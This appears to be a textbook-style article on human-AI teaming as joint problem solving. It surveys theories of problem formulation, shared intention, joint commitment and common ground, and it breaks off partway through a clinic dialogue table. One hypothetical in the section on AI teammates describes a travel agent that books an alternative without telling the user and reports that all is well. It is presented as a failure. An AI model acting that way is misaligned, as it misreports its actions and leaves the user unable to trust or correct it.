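# Human-AI Teaming as Joint Problem Solving: Formulating Problems Together and Dividing the Cognitive Work

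## What it means to formulate a problem together

Human-AI teaming is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue a task together and each contribute part of the thinking. Researchers in computing, psychology and design have studied this since about 1960, under names including man-computer symbiosis, human-AI collaboration and co-construction. In most everyday use of AI, a person states a task, the system carries it out, and the person judges the result. In joint problem solving, the partners also formulate the problem together, which means deciding what to achieve, under which constraints, and what will count as success.

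Suppose a clinic manager wants software that will reduce missed appointments. She asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code largely by itself, to build a program that texts every patient 24 hours before their visit. The agent builds it, and she accepts it after checking that the messages go out on time. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) describes this as the standard way for people and AI to cooperate on software, in which a person specifies the program, the agent tries to build it, and tests and manual review show whether it succeeded. The person has to write thorough tests and read code carefully, and developers find both tasks monotonous and easy to get wrong.

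Now suppose the manager brings the same wish, and the agent starts by reading the appointment records. Many of the patients who missed a visit had phoned the clinic in the two days before it. The agent asks whether they were trying to cancel. The manager asks the reception staff and learns that they were, and that the line is usually busy. She and the agent replace the plain reminder with a message that patients can answer to cancel, and the program then offers the slot to the next person on the waiting list. She also adds a constraint that isn't in the records. The message must not name the department, because some patients share a phone. The measure of success changes from missed appointments to unfilled slots, which the original reminder program could have left empty even if it passed every test.

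Some current tools build in part of this second pattern. In *OSFoundry* (2026), a system in which AI agents write and modify operating systems, one agent reads the developer's request and the existing code, looks for missing or conflicting information, and asks the developer about whatever remains open. It writes a plan and a specification only once it and the developer share an interpretation of the intended behavior, the limits of the task and the constraints of the system. A written specification also preserves the developer's intent. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) points out that intent stated only in a chat session is lost when the session ends, so teammates cannot review it and later agents cannot read it. Questions like those in OSFoundry mostly fill gaps in what the developer already wants, whereas the clinic's agent asked a question that led the manager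 to want something else.

### Well-defined and ill-defined problems

Some problems need more formulating than others. The rules of chess specify the starting position, the legal moves and what counts as winning. Designing a house has no comparable starting point, set of allowed moves or test of success. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) is the classic account of this difference. It uses "well structured" and "ill structured" for what others call well-defined and ill-defined problems.

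His criteria rest on the idea of a problem space: the states that a solver can consider, together with the moves that lead from one to another. A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of these conditions:

- There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
- A problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
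- It can represent the possible moves, including moves a solver might consider that turn out to be illegal.
- It can represent any knowledge the solver may acquire about the problem.
- Where the solver acts on the outside world, the space reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The architect's task meets almost none of these criteria. Nobody can list in advance all the structures and materials an architect might consider (Simon's list includes wood, ice and camel's hides). Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. The client supplies some needs and a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it as a constraint. Most of the other requirements emerge during the design. For example, the indoor temperature that the heating system must maintain becomes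 part of the problem only when the architect reaches that system.

Simon did not think well-structured and ill-structured problems were cleanly separate. Choosing a single chess move is a fairly well-structured problem, but a whole game is ill structured because the opponent's replies keep redefining what the player has to solve. Designing a house is also ill structured as a whole, although at any moment the architect works on a manageable, well-structured piece. Even proving a theorem, where a mechanical checker can test the proof, stops being well structured once the solver borrows an idea from outside the original problem space.

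He concluded that problems generally start out ill structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. AI researchers had studied the prepared problems and left the preparation to informal discussion. The clinic manager's one-line instruction is a prepared problem, so the agent that builds the reminder program starts after the most important choices have been made.

### Why attempts at a solution change the problem

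Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that many problems of public policy cannot be formulated first and solved second. They called such problems "wicked", meaning stubborn and tricky rather than evil. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information a planner needs to understand it depends on the planner's ideas for solving it. For example, if poverty means low income, its causes may lie in the regional economy, in people's skills, in their health or elsewhere. Each possible cause suggests a remedy, so a planner who settles on one description of the problem has also chosen a direction for the solution.

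Rittel and Webber added that planners have no rule for when to stop, that solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and that every serious attempt has consequences that nobody can undo.

Rittel and Webber disagreed with Simon about substance as well as vocabulary. Simon thought familiar methods could handle ill structured problems. A solver works on a small, well structured piece while a second process keeps retrieving new constraints and goals from memory and adding them to the problem space. On this view, formulating a problem is a kind of search. Rittel and Webber replied, in effect, that different people have a stake in the answer and judge it by different values, and that knowledge can't settle which values should prevail. The clinic's problem has some of both elements. The agent could find the unanswered phone calls by search, but whether filled slots matter more than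 the patients who never read text messages depends on whose interests count.

Design research offers evidence of how people reformulate a problem as they work on it. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) asked nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. Each designer worked alone for two and a half hours while thinking aloud, and could request prepared sheets of information about the client, the passengers and the materials. None of them treated the assignment as fixed. One decided that "litter system" included carrying the litter off the train, then narrowed the job again as time ran short. Another thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. That led him to ask about the train's toilets, and he learned to his dismay that they already worked that way. He decided to change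 the toilets as well, began to sketch a container that would suck in and compress all the waste, and asked to discuss his interpretation of the assignment with the railway. Five design teachers later gave his concept the highest score for creativity and the second-highest overall.

All nine designers also concluded that newspapers should stay out of the bin. They each connected the facts that newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, passengers left them on the luggage racks, cleaners complained about them, and the railway was considering recycling. Each designer believed the idea was original, although 21 students had reached it in an earlier study. Dorst and Cross interpret this as a cycle. Designers find a partial pattern in the information, use it to sketch a partial solution, and then return to the problem with that solution and see it differently. They repeat this until the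 problem and solution fit. The study was small and took place in a laboratory, so it shows that the cycle occurs but not how common it is.

The designers in that experiment worked alone. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* (2013) reports the same back-and-forth in design teams. It occurred regularly, often when the team leader prompted it, and tended to accompany expressions of uncertainty.

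### Licklider's proposal

The idea of bringing a computer into this cycle is older than the research on designers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted machines to help with what he called "formulative thinking", as they already helped to solve problems that people had formulated. Using a computer at the time meant thinking the problem through completely, handing it to a programmer and waiting. Licklider imagined a commander directing a battle this way, formulating the problem today and seeing the programmer tomorrow. A week later the machine calculates for 47 seconds and prints 20 feet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation. He thought many problems could be solved faster by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in the reasoning or unexpected turns in the solution. Other problems, he wrote, could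 not be formulated at all without a computer's help.

To see what a machine might contribute, Licklider kept a record in the spring and summer of 1957 of how he spent his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went to getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. For example, he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the data comparable, then saw what he needed within seconds. He also noticed that clerical feasibility, more than intellectual capability, determined what he chose to attempt. This matters for formulation because the clerical work limited which problems he took on. Licklider recorded only himself, and he said he hoped the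 record was not typical.

In Licklider's division of labor, people would set the goals, supply the motivation, form hypotheses, define the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run simulations, transform data and do the routine work between decisions. This fits a little awkwardly with his aim of involving computers in formulating problems, because it gives every part of the formulation to the person. The machine changes the formulation only indirectly, by quickly showing what follows from it or by plotting the data in several ways for someone who is not sure what he wants. Licklider said people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most things. How much of his division survives is an open question, though *Accelerating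 Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) still found strong human orchestration in the most successful collaborations it documents.

### The joint problem space

Licklider described who would do what, but said little about how two partners reach a shared understanding of a problem. Jeremy Roschelle and Stephanie Teasley (1995) studied this directly in *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving*. They recorded pairs of high-school students using a computer simulation of motion. The students had to adjust arrows representing velocity and acceleration until an object moved in the same way as a ball on the screen.

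Roschelle and Teasley proposed that such a pair builds a joint problem space, which extends Simon's notion of a problem space to two people. It contains the partners' shared goals, their descriptions of the current situation, the moves they know to be available, and the connections among these. It exists only as long as the partners maintain it, and the recordings show them doing so. One student would begin a sentence with "if" and the other would finish it with the consequence. They narrated their mouse actions so that their partner could follow their intentions. When one misunderstood, they cleared it up before going on. At times, though, one student pursued an idea alone and later returned to explain it.

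This led to a distinction that researchers still use. In *cooperation*, partners divide the task and each takes responsibility for a part, while in *collaboration* they work on the same problem together and keep a shared conception of it. Partners can move from one to the other. The clinic manager and the agent collaborate when they settle on the cancellation message, then cooperate when the agent writes the code while she trains the reception staff.

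Most human-AI dialogue falls short of this standard. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026, *Bridging Talk and Thought*) analyzed conversations from nine datasets in which people, AI systems or both solved problems. They coded who planned, monitored and evaluated the work, and whether speakers were regulating themselves, steering a partner or managing the effort as a group. They class an exchange as cooperation or tool use when one side sets the goals and checks progress while the other only responds. In the human-AI conversations, people did most of the self-regulation and the AI systems mainly reacted. The coding relies partly on wording, treating "we" and "us" as signs of shared regulation, so it is a rough measure for chatbots, which can use these words without sharing a goal with the user.

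### Four arrangements

Human-AI work can be sorted by who decides how the problem is formulated. Licklider observed that people give computers courses, meaning exact steps, but give one another goals and a way to recognize when the job is done. A person who gives a machine courses is using a tool, and one who gives it goals is delegating, but in both cases the person finishes formulating the problem before the machine starts.

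| Arrangement | Who settles the formulation | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | The person, who also chooses the steps | The manager has a program sort the appointments by date |
| Delegating | The person, who leaves the steps to the AI system | The manager orders a reminder program and tests it |
| Taking advice | The person, after hearing the AI system's proposals | The manager asks why patients miss visits, then decides alone what to do |
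| Joint problem solving | Both, through proposals that build on one another | Manager and agent replace the reminder with a cancellation message and revise it as results come in |

Joint problem solving is hardest to distinguish from taking advice, because a person usually keeps the final say in both. But a person can have the final say without being the main author, as when a client approves every drawing of a house that the architect largely conceived. In joint problem solving, the AI system helps shape the formulation and then also works from it, so its later findings can change the goal again. Whether a machine can fully share a goal depends on stricter conditions, which philosophers state in terms of intentions and commitments.

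Another typology, in Weiss's *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), distinguishes instruction, delegation, assistance and co-creation by how independently the AI system works and how often it acts without waiting for input. Both are low in his example of instruction, where a user types "Help me write a pattern", explains that he means a design pattern rather than, say, a knitting pattern, and finally tells the system to ask him questions. Weiss notes that a user who works this way may revise his own understanding of the task. So a system with little independence can still help shape a problem, while a highly independent one can spend hours on a goal it had no part in setting. Although independence and initiative are easier to observe, they do not show who formulated the problem.

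### Two hard cases

A long chat is still delegation if the user alone supplies the requirements. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tests agents on software tasks that the user either describes in full at the outset or reveals request by request. The second approach takes many more turns, but the final requirements and acceptance checks are the same, and the requirements still come only from the user. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and AI practitioners and identified a similar pattern they call weak collaboration. The user keeps refining prompts and correcting outputs, which looks like partnership, but the user does nearly all the work of noticing and repairing misunderstandings.

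*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified the task at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. Some were presumably stating requirements they already had in mind, while others may have learned what they wanted from the agent's work, and counting turns cannot distinguish these cases.

A single remark can change the problem that the partners are solving. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to the product, changes to how the partners produce it, and changes to the target, meaning the standard for judging it. In its example, a user asks an AI system for an image of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter image changes the product, and asking for several rough versions first changes the procedure. The user then realizes from the results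 that he wants a warm neighborhood café instead, and saying so changes the standard for every image so far. Fourati and colleagues therefore hold that the amount of interaction matters less than what it changes.

This does not mean that the user and the system formulated the café together. The system made pictures, and the user drew the conclusion, much as the train designers drew theirs from facts about newspapers and toilets. If the system had suggested the neighborhood café, and the user had accepted and hired a photographer, he would have been taking advice. If the two had gone on to develop the café together, with each new image prompting both to make further proposals about what the picture was for, that one suggestion would have started joint problem solving. Often nobody notices when this happens. A user who repeatedly asks for an image to look "more human" may seem to be making small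 corrections, and only later discover that he has been asking for a different picture.

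## What makes an activity joint

Two strangers on a crowded sidewalk adjust to each other, but they are not walking together. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) takes this example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A person and a chatbot also adjust to each other's messages, so adjustment alone does not show that they are solving a problem together. Since about 1990, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to state what else is required. Their answers differ most clearly in cases where something goes wrong.

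Suppose Mara and Tom live at opposite ends of Leeds and plan to travel together to a wedding in Edinburgh. They have agreed on the 9:15 train. Mara will buy the tickets and Tom will book the hotel. The evening before, Mara learns from a notice on her phone that the railway has cancelled the train, and Tom doesn't know yet.

### Intentions that interlock

In 1992 Michael Bratman used the term "shared cooperative activity" for things people do together, such as painting a house or singing a duet. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Each partner adjusts to what the other does and intends, wants the joint activity to happen, and will help a partner in difficulty. A partner who would help in at least one relevant circumstance meets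 Bratman's condition for mutual support.

He builds these features out of the planning that individuals do alone. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month may not know how she will get from the airport to the house. Her plan is partial, but it already tells her to find a plane ticket, rules out a trip to Paris on the same dates, and stays in place unless she learns something new. For Bratman, an intention is an element of such a plan. Two people share an intention when their individual plans connect in the right way, and his 2022 restatement gives five conditions. For Mara and Tom they are:

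- Each intends that they travel to Edinburgh together.
- Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. Mara could get them both there by locking Tom in the trunk of her car, but that would not count.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, or "mesh", and that they respond to each other on the way.
- Each will keep the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does.
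- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

After the cancellation, Mara still intends that the two of them travel, so she needs another route that works for both and can't consistently take the last seat on a coach. Because her intention includes Tom's part in the trip, she also has a reason to tell him before he sets out for the station. Bratman derives all this from the norms of rational planning. He would call Mara irrational, other things equal, if she said nothing and left alone, but he treats whether she also wronged Tom as a separate question. Partners who exchange promises acquire obligations, but people can also share activities that are trivial, immoral or coerced, where obligations may not arise. Members of a string quartet who all denied owing each other anything could still play together.

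Gilbert disagrees, arguing in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people share an intention when, and only when, they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". She also expects any adequate account to explain their obligations to each other. On her view, the fact that Tom and Mara were going together is enough for Tom to be able to complain that she let him down. This difference matters for machines because it is easier to imagine software that plans consistently than software that owes somebody an explanation.

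Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms might also produce it. His account also lets partners act for different reasons. Suppose Mara and Tom plan to take a train to Edinburgh together, Mara to see her friend marry and Tom mostly for a weekend in the city. Their different reasons don't matter as long as the train runs. If the railway cancels it, Mara will accept any coach that arrives before the ceremony, while Tom would rather take a comfortable train the next day. They shared an intention without settling what would count as success, so they still have part of the problem to formulate.

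### Commitment and the duty to report

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, reached a stronger requirement by asking why a convoy of two cars holds together. Driver A leads and driver B follows until he recognizes the way home. Suppose each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realizes he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. The arrangement is fragile even if neither driver gives up. When A turns into a side street, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the road and drive on.

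They therefore define a joint commitment, which they call a joint persistent goal. In slightly simplified notation, partners x and y have one toward a goal p, for a reason q, when:

JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL [MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p)

MB stands for mutual belief and MG for a mutual goal. The partners mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it. WMG is a mutual weak goal. The partners go on believing that each has p as a weak goal until they mutually believe that p has come true, that it never will (□¬p), or that the reason q no longer holds. A partner has a weak goal in any of three situations:

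- She does not believe that p is true yet, and she wants it to become true.
- She believes that p is true and wants both partners to know it.
- She believes that p is impossible and wants both partners to know that.

A joint intention is a joint commitment to carry out an action, with both partners believing throughout that they are doing it together. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) use the convoy example again and describe such a group as acting more like a single agent with its own beliefs and goals.

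Let p be "Mara and Tom have travelled to Edinburgh on the 9:15". Mara now believes that p is impossible, so she drops it as a goal. The joint commitment ends at that moment, and her commitment to making the cancellation known to both of them replaces it. She has to keep trying until she succeeds, so a text message that Tom hasn't opened is not enough. Tom can pack without checking the timetable every hour, because he can count on her to tell him. The same duty applies when a goal has been achieved. Levesque and colleagues use this duty to explain why contracts usually specify concrete deliverables, and why people keep saying "uh-huh" and "OK" while they work together.

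What Mara has to tell Tom depends on what p is. If they committed themselves to reaching the wedding, the cancellation rules out only one way of getting there, and the definition requires Mara to report it only if they had also jointly committed to taking the train as a step. Partners who have never made clear what they are committed to can therefore disagree in good faith about what they have to tell each other.

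The theory makes the strong assumptions that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually and that they do not suspect each other. If Tom doubts that Mara really wants to go, they have no joint commitment, even if Mara thinks they do. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their definition states what a partner must recognize in the other but gives no method for recognizing it.

### Shared plans, full and partial

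Joint commitment binds partners to a goal but specifies little about the steps for reaching it. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) add these steps in a model intended as a specification for collaborative computer agents. In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. A "recipe" in this model is a set of smaller actions that, when done under certain constraints, amount to performing the larger one.

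A group has a shared plan when its members mutually believe in a recipe, intend that the whole action succeed and that their collaborators succeed in their parts, and have individual or shared plans for those parts. Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. For example, Dan intends to make the lasagna, which commits him to working out how. He also intends that Kate be able to make the appetizer, which stops him from using the only pan when she needs it and may lead him to help, but doesn't commit him to cooking the appetizer himself. Their model doesn't include a mental state that belongs to the group itself, and they object to such a state partly because it seems to require engineers to design together all the agents that might cooperate, which would rule out a team of people and machines.

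A shared plan is full when the group has completely determined how it will act, and partial until then. For example, Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs but not chosen a recipe. According to Grosz and Kraus, an agent must know some way of finding out how to do something to have even a partial individual plan for it. Kate can have a partial plan to assemble a bicycle that arrives in a box, because she can read the instructions. A full plan becomes partial again when a step fails.

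Mara and Tom's plan has just broken down. Tom's hotel booking still stands, but Mara has no way to do her part, and only she knows that the recipe they both believed in no longer works. She also intends that Tom succeed in his part. The cheapest coach would arrive after the hotel desk closes, so she cannot choose it without asking whether he can change the booking. They would probably end up weighing an earlier coach against a different hotel, which is joint problem solving on a small scale. It is narrower than the clinic case because Mara and Tom are repairing the way to perform an action they identified long ago, whereas the clinic manager and her agent had to discover which action they wanted.

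### Common ground and its repair

All three accounts need the partners' intentions to be mutual or out in the open. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, imagines Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting, believe that the other expects it, believe that the other knows this, and so on without end. Even four rounds of "each knows that each knows" produce 30 propositions for two people, and more than 11,000 for a guide and nine tourists. People can't be checking all of these. Clark prefers a solution based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis, in which Ken and Maggy share a basis for their beliefs. Their spoken agreement is that basis, because it shows each of them that they will meet and that the other has the same evidence. Common ground is the sum of what people know, believe, perceive and assume together in this way.

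People build common ground as they talk, a process that *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls grounding. A speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and she answers "no" only after he says "yeah". His question was not common ground until she could answer it. Listeners mostly show understanding through acknowledgments such as "uh-huh", a reply that makes sense, or unbroken attention. Partners look for enough evidence for their current purposes and try to keep their combined effort low, so people often say something rough and let the listener help fix it.

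If Mara texts "9:15 cancelled, 8:30 coach instead?" and Tom answers "fine, I'll ask for an early breakfast", his reply shows that he understood. A thumbs-up might mean that he accepts the coach or only that he saw the message. That would be enough for a change of platform, but probably not for a nonrefundable ticket. When no reply comes, partners often switch to another medium. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of a man who has arranged by email to meet a friend at a restaurant and may telephone if he gets no answer.

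Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extend these ideas from conversation to relay races, traffic and surgery. For them an activity is joint only if the parties intend to work together and their work is interdependent. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and staple the halves together are working in parallel. Partners also enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly tacit agreement to support coordination, to give up some short-term goals for the sake of it, and to say so before dropping out. Three requirements follow from this:

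- **Predictability.** Partners can anticipate one another's actions, and each tries to act in ways the others can anticipate.
- **Common ground.** All parties maintain it, and they repair it when they notice a faulty assumption.
- **Directability.** Partners can change what the others are doing as conditions and priorities change.

Klein and colleagues describe an operation in which the patient's heart slowed dangerously while the senior anesthesiologist was out of the room. The junior anesthesiologist corrected this, but the heart then beat a little too fast. When the senior doctor returned and remarked on the fast rate, the junior one replied briefly that it was better than a slow one. The senior doctor understood from this what he had missed, because the two already shared so much knowledge.

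Research on teams has a related notion, the *shared mental model*, which is a similar understanding among team members of the task, the equipment and who does what that lets them predict each other's actions. Unlike common ground, it doesn't require members to know that they share it. Mara and Tom have a shared mental model if both think of the coach station as the obvious fallback, even if neither knows that the other thinks so. If both go there, they will meet by luck. Klein and colleagues treat common ground more as a continuing process of testing and repairing mutual understanding than as having the same knowledge. For Mara and Tom, directability means that Tom can reply "don't buy anything yet" and Mara will stop.

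### Can an AI system be a teammate?

Calling an AI system a teammate means that it can be one of the two participants in these accounts. Suppose Mara plans the journey with an AI agent that can read timetables and pay with her bank card. The claim that the agent is her teammate rests on several premises, some of which could be true even if others are false.

An AI agent may be able to hold intentions in Bratman's sense, because he defines an intention by its role in planning, and nothing in that role obviously requires a human brain. If an agent helping Mara travel to a friend's wedding keeps a plan for the trip, rejects a booking that clashes with it, and looks for a coach when the railway cancels the train, it behaves much as it would if it had an intention. The conditions about the partner are harder to meet. If the friend calls off the wedding and Mara loses interest in the trip, an agent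 that keeps searching for coaches has a goal that isn't tied to hers.

*A Cognitive Model for Collaborative Agents* (Ferguson and Allen, 2011) gives an example in which one agent, working on a larger job, asks another to move a box, and the second agrees. The first can expect the box to be moved, but it can't tell whether the second is moving it to help with the larger job. They have a shared task only after they agree to do that job together, and the designers of some dialogue systems have built in this distinction. Most instructions that people give AI systems are like the request to move the box, in that they don't establish a shared task.

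**It keeps commitments.** A practical test, drawn from the theory of joint commitment, is what the partner does when the goal turns out to be finished or hopeless. Mara's agent passes if it reports the cancellation and persists until she has taken it in, and fails if it books something else without telling her and announces that all is well. Developers can build an agent that passes, provided it has a lasting record, because an agent that starts every session afresh cannot keep a commitment from one session to the next. However, by the theory's definition, a user who doubts that the agent is pursuing her goal has no joint commitment with it, yet users have good reasons to doubt and to check. Levesque and colleagues note that treaties usually depend on ways of verifying compliance, and checking an agent's work might build confidence in a similar way.

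A partner in a joint activity models the other partner. Clark thinks people only pretend that a chatbot is such a partner. They know tacitly that it is not a real agent, treat it as a depicted character, and try to build common ground that suits the pretense. He points out that chatbots have no childhood, hometown or profession, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can discuss quarks with one as she would with a colleague. This seems only partly right for current systems. Some keep records of earlier sessions with a user, and the physicist can find out what a chatbot knows about quarks by asking. But she has to ask, whereas two physicists who have just met can assume a great deal about what the other knows. The evidence on repairing misunderstandings counts more strongly against treating chatbots as partners. The users Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed did nearly all the work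 of noticing and fixing misunderstandings, but the Basic Compact gives every party a share of that work.

The agent can't bear responsibility as a human partner can. If it buys two nonrefundable tickets for the wrong day, Mara loses the money, or perhaps the company that sells the agent refunds her. The agent can record what it did and help fix the mistake, but it has nothing to lose, and nobody can hold it responsible as Tom could hold Mara. Bratman's conditions for joint action don't require obligations, so a partner that can't bear them might still act jointly. Gilbert's account does require them, so on her view the agent seems unable to act jointly.

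The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the word "teammate" misleads designers as well as users. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that it encourages designers to imitate people instead of building on what computers do differently, and that it obscures the responsibility of the people in charge. He prefers to think of AI systems as powerful tools, and says more automation need not mean less human control. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure while the photographer frames the picture and decides when to take it. On this approach, Mara would get a display of the remaining routes with their prices and arrival times, a confirmation step before any payment, and a way to undo the payment.

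Defenders of "teammate" can reply that a machine qualifies if its behavior fits the conditions, whatever goes on inside it. Some of the definitions came from computer scientists who had machines in mind. According to a footnote in *On Acting Together*, "his" can also be read as "her" or, for robots, "its". The reply also has some support in philosophy. In *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) note that four decades of explaining joint action by special states of the agents, such as shared intentions, have left lasting disagreement. They propose an account based on the notion of a collective goal, which does not assume any such state.

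The functional reply is persuasive about coordination. If the agent reports failures, repairs misunderstandings and stops when Mara tells it to, she can plan with it much as she would with Tom. But the reply does not address Shneiderman's point about responsibility. It also makes the claim harder to establish than it looks, because the conditions concern what a partner *would* do if things went wrong. Mara would learn almost nothing about whether the agent reports cancellations from a hundred journeys on which every train ran.

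The two sides also agree on more than their terms suggest. Shneiderman's display could propose a route that changes what Mara wants from the weekend, and a teammate in the functional sense still needs a stop button. They disagree about what the person owes in return. In a joint commitment, both partners have a duty to report to each other, so if Mara decides not to go, she should tell her partner. She has a practical reason to tell either the agent or Tom, since they may otherwise buy the tickets, but on Gilbert's account she also owes it to Tom.

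## Dialogue as changes to a shared problem state

Mara and Tom could settle on a replacement coach in two short messages. To build a computer that can take part in such an exchange, designers have to work out what each message changes. In the early 2000s, James Allen, George Ferguson and Nate Blaylock, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, did this with a model they called collaborative problem solving. Theories of shared plans and joint intentions describe what partners must believe and intend, whereas this model describes how they reach agreement by talking. In the model, the partners keep a common record of the problem, and each remark is an attempt to change it.

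In *Managing Communicative Intentions with Collaborative Problem Solving*, Blaylock, Allen and Ferguson wanted to cover conversations that earlier systems could not handle. Most of those systems assumed that the user made every decision and the computer only supplied information. They also dealt with either making a plan or carrying one out, though people often do both at once. In one of the paper's examples, an ambulance leaves for the town of Parma before the partners have chosen a hospital for the patient.

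### Four levels

In another example, a dispatcher suggests using ambulance one. The system answers that ambulance one is too far away and ambulance two is closer, and suggests using that instead. The dispatcher agrees. The model describes this exchange at four levels:

- In individual problem solving, each partner privately chooses objectives, finds ways to reach them and acts on them, in any order. Comparing the distances of the two ambulances belongs here.
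- In collaborative problem solving, the partners have a joint state, which contains their agreed goals, plans and resources and the situation as they both understand it. By the end, it includes ambulance two.
- In interaction, they negotiate changes to the joint state. A partner can begin a proposal, continue it by adding something, complete it by accepting it as it stands, or reject it. The system rejects ambulance one and begins a proposal to use ambulance two.
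- In communication, they perform the speech acts that carry these moves, such as saying "Let's use it."

Neither partner can change the joint state alone. A remark that neither accepts nor refuses a proposal keeps it open. For example, when a medication assistant tells a user to take his Zoloft and he asks where it is, the proposal stays open. It takes effect only when he hears that the pills are on the counter, says "OK" and takes one.

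### What the joint state contains

Blaylock and Allen, in *A Collaborative Problem-Solving Model of Dialogue*, gave the model a formal version in 2005. It has six kinds of object:

| Object | What it is | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A goal or action that the partners may pursue | Reduce missed appointments |
| Recipe | A way to achieve an objective, made up of smaller objectives | Text every patient the day before |
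| Constraint | A restriction on another object or on a choice | The message must not name the department |
| Evaluation | An assessment of one option in a particular context | The text would duplicate a letter |
| Situation | The world as the partners believe it to be, or a possible world | Patients find the phone line busy |
| Resource | Any other thing or concept they use | The waiting list |

The model also gives each decision a *slot*, which holds the options the partners have identified, the evaluations of each option, any constraints on which options to consider, and the option they have adopted, if any. In a recorded conversation that Blaylock and Allen analyze, one speaker says that they had better ship a boxcar of oranges to Bath by 8 a.m. Bath fills the destination slot. The cargo slot stays open, with the constraint that whatever fills it must be oranges, and the deadline applies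 to the whole objective.

Later the same speaker describes a route step by step and asks how it sounds. Before this, the route is only an identified option, although both speakers have discussed it for several turns. The other speaker replies that the oranges would reach Bath at 7 a.m. The first answers "good", accepting that evaluation and proposing that they adopt the route.

The partners change the joint state through eight families of operation. They *focus* on an object or *defocus* from it, and they *identify* something as an option. They *adopt* an option to commit to it, or *abandon* it. They *select* an objective to start carrying it out, *defer* it to suspend the work while remaining committed, and *release* it when they believe they have achieved it. These operations distinguish cases that can look the same from outside. If the clinic's agent stops working on the reminder program,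 the partners may have deferred, abandoned or released that objective, and the agent should expect to return to it only if they deferred it.

### When both partners have adopted a goal

A goal enters the joint state when one partner proposes adopting it, the other accepts without adding anything, and each has shown that they understood the other's move. The last requirement comes from the theory of grounding. In the freight conversation, the second speaker says "okay" to shipping the oranges, but the goal becomes joint only when the first speaker continues in a way that shows he heard the "okay". He then starts to propose moving a boxcar to Corning and breaks off to check that there are oranges there. His partner answers the question but never acknowledges the proposal, so the proposal doesn't enter the joint state. In the model, a short silence after an acceptance counts as a sign that the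 partner heard it.

A listener must also recognize when a remark is a proposal. Ferguson and Allen (2006), in *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving*, discuss a user who tells an office assistant, "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class." If she is reporting a wish, "OK" is a suitable reply. If she is describing something she is doing herself, the assistant might wish her good luck. If she is proposing that they buy it together, the assistant can answer "OK, let's do that", which commits it to the purchase too. The system favors interpreting such remarks as proposals because it is an assistant.

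Understanding a proposal doesn't mean accepting it. To go ahead with the purchase, the assistant needs to agree on a budget with the user, so it asks her for one. Her answer of $1,500 is sensible, but if the assistant knows that only $1,000 is available, it should reject the figure and explain why.

### The clinic conversation, turn by turn

Suppose the clinic manager and her agent arrive at the cancellation message in seven turns. The table shows the joint state after each turn, assuming both partners hear and understand everything immediately.

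| Turn | Move | Joint state afterwards | Proposals still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager proposes reducing missed appointments. | Empty | Objective: fewer missed appointments |
| 2 | The agent agrees and proposes texting every patient a reminder the day before. | Objective: fewer missed appointments | Recipe: reminder texts |
| 3 | The manager refuses, because patients already get a reminder letter. | Objective: fewer missed appointments. Recipe: none (option identified: reminder texts) | Evaluation: the texts would duplicate the letter |
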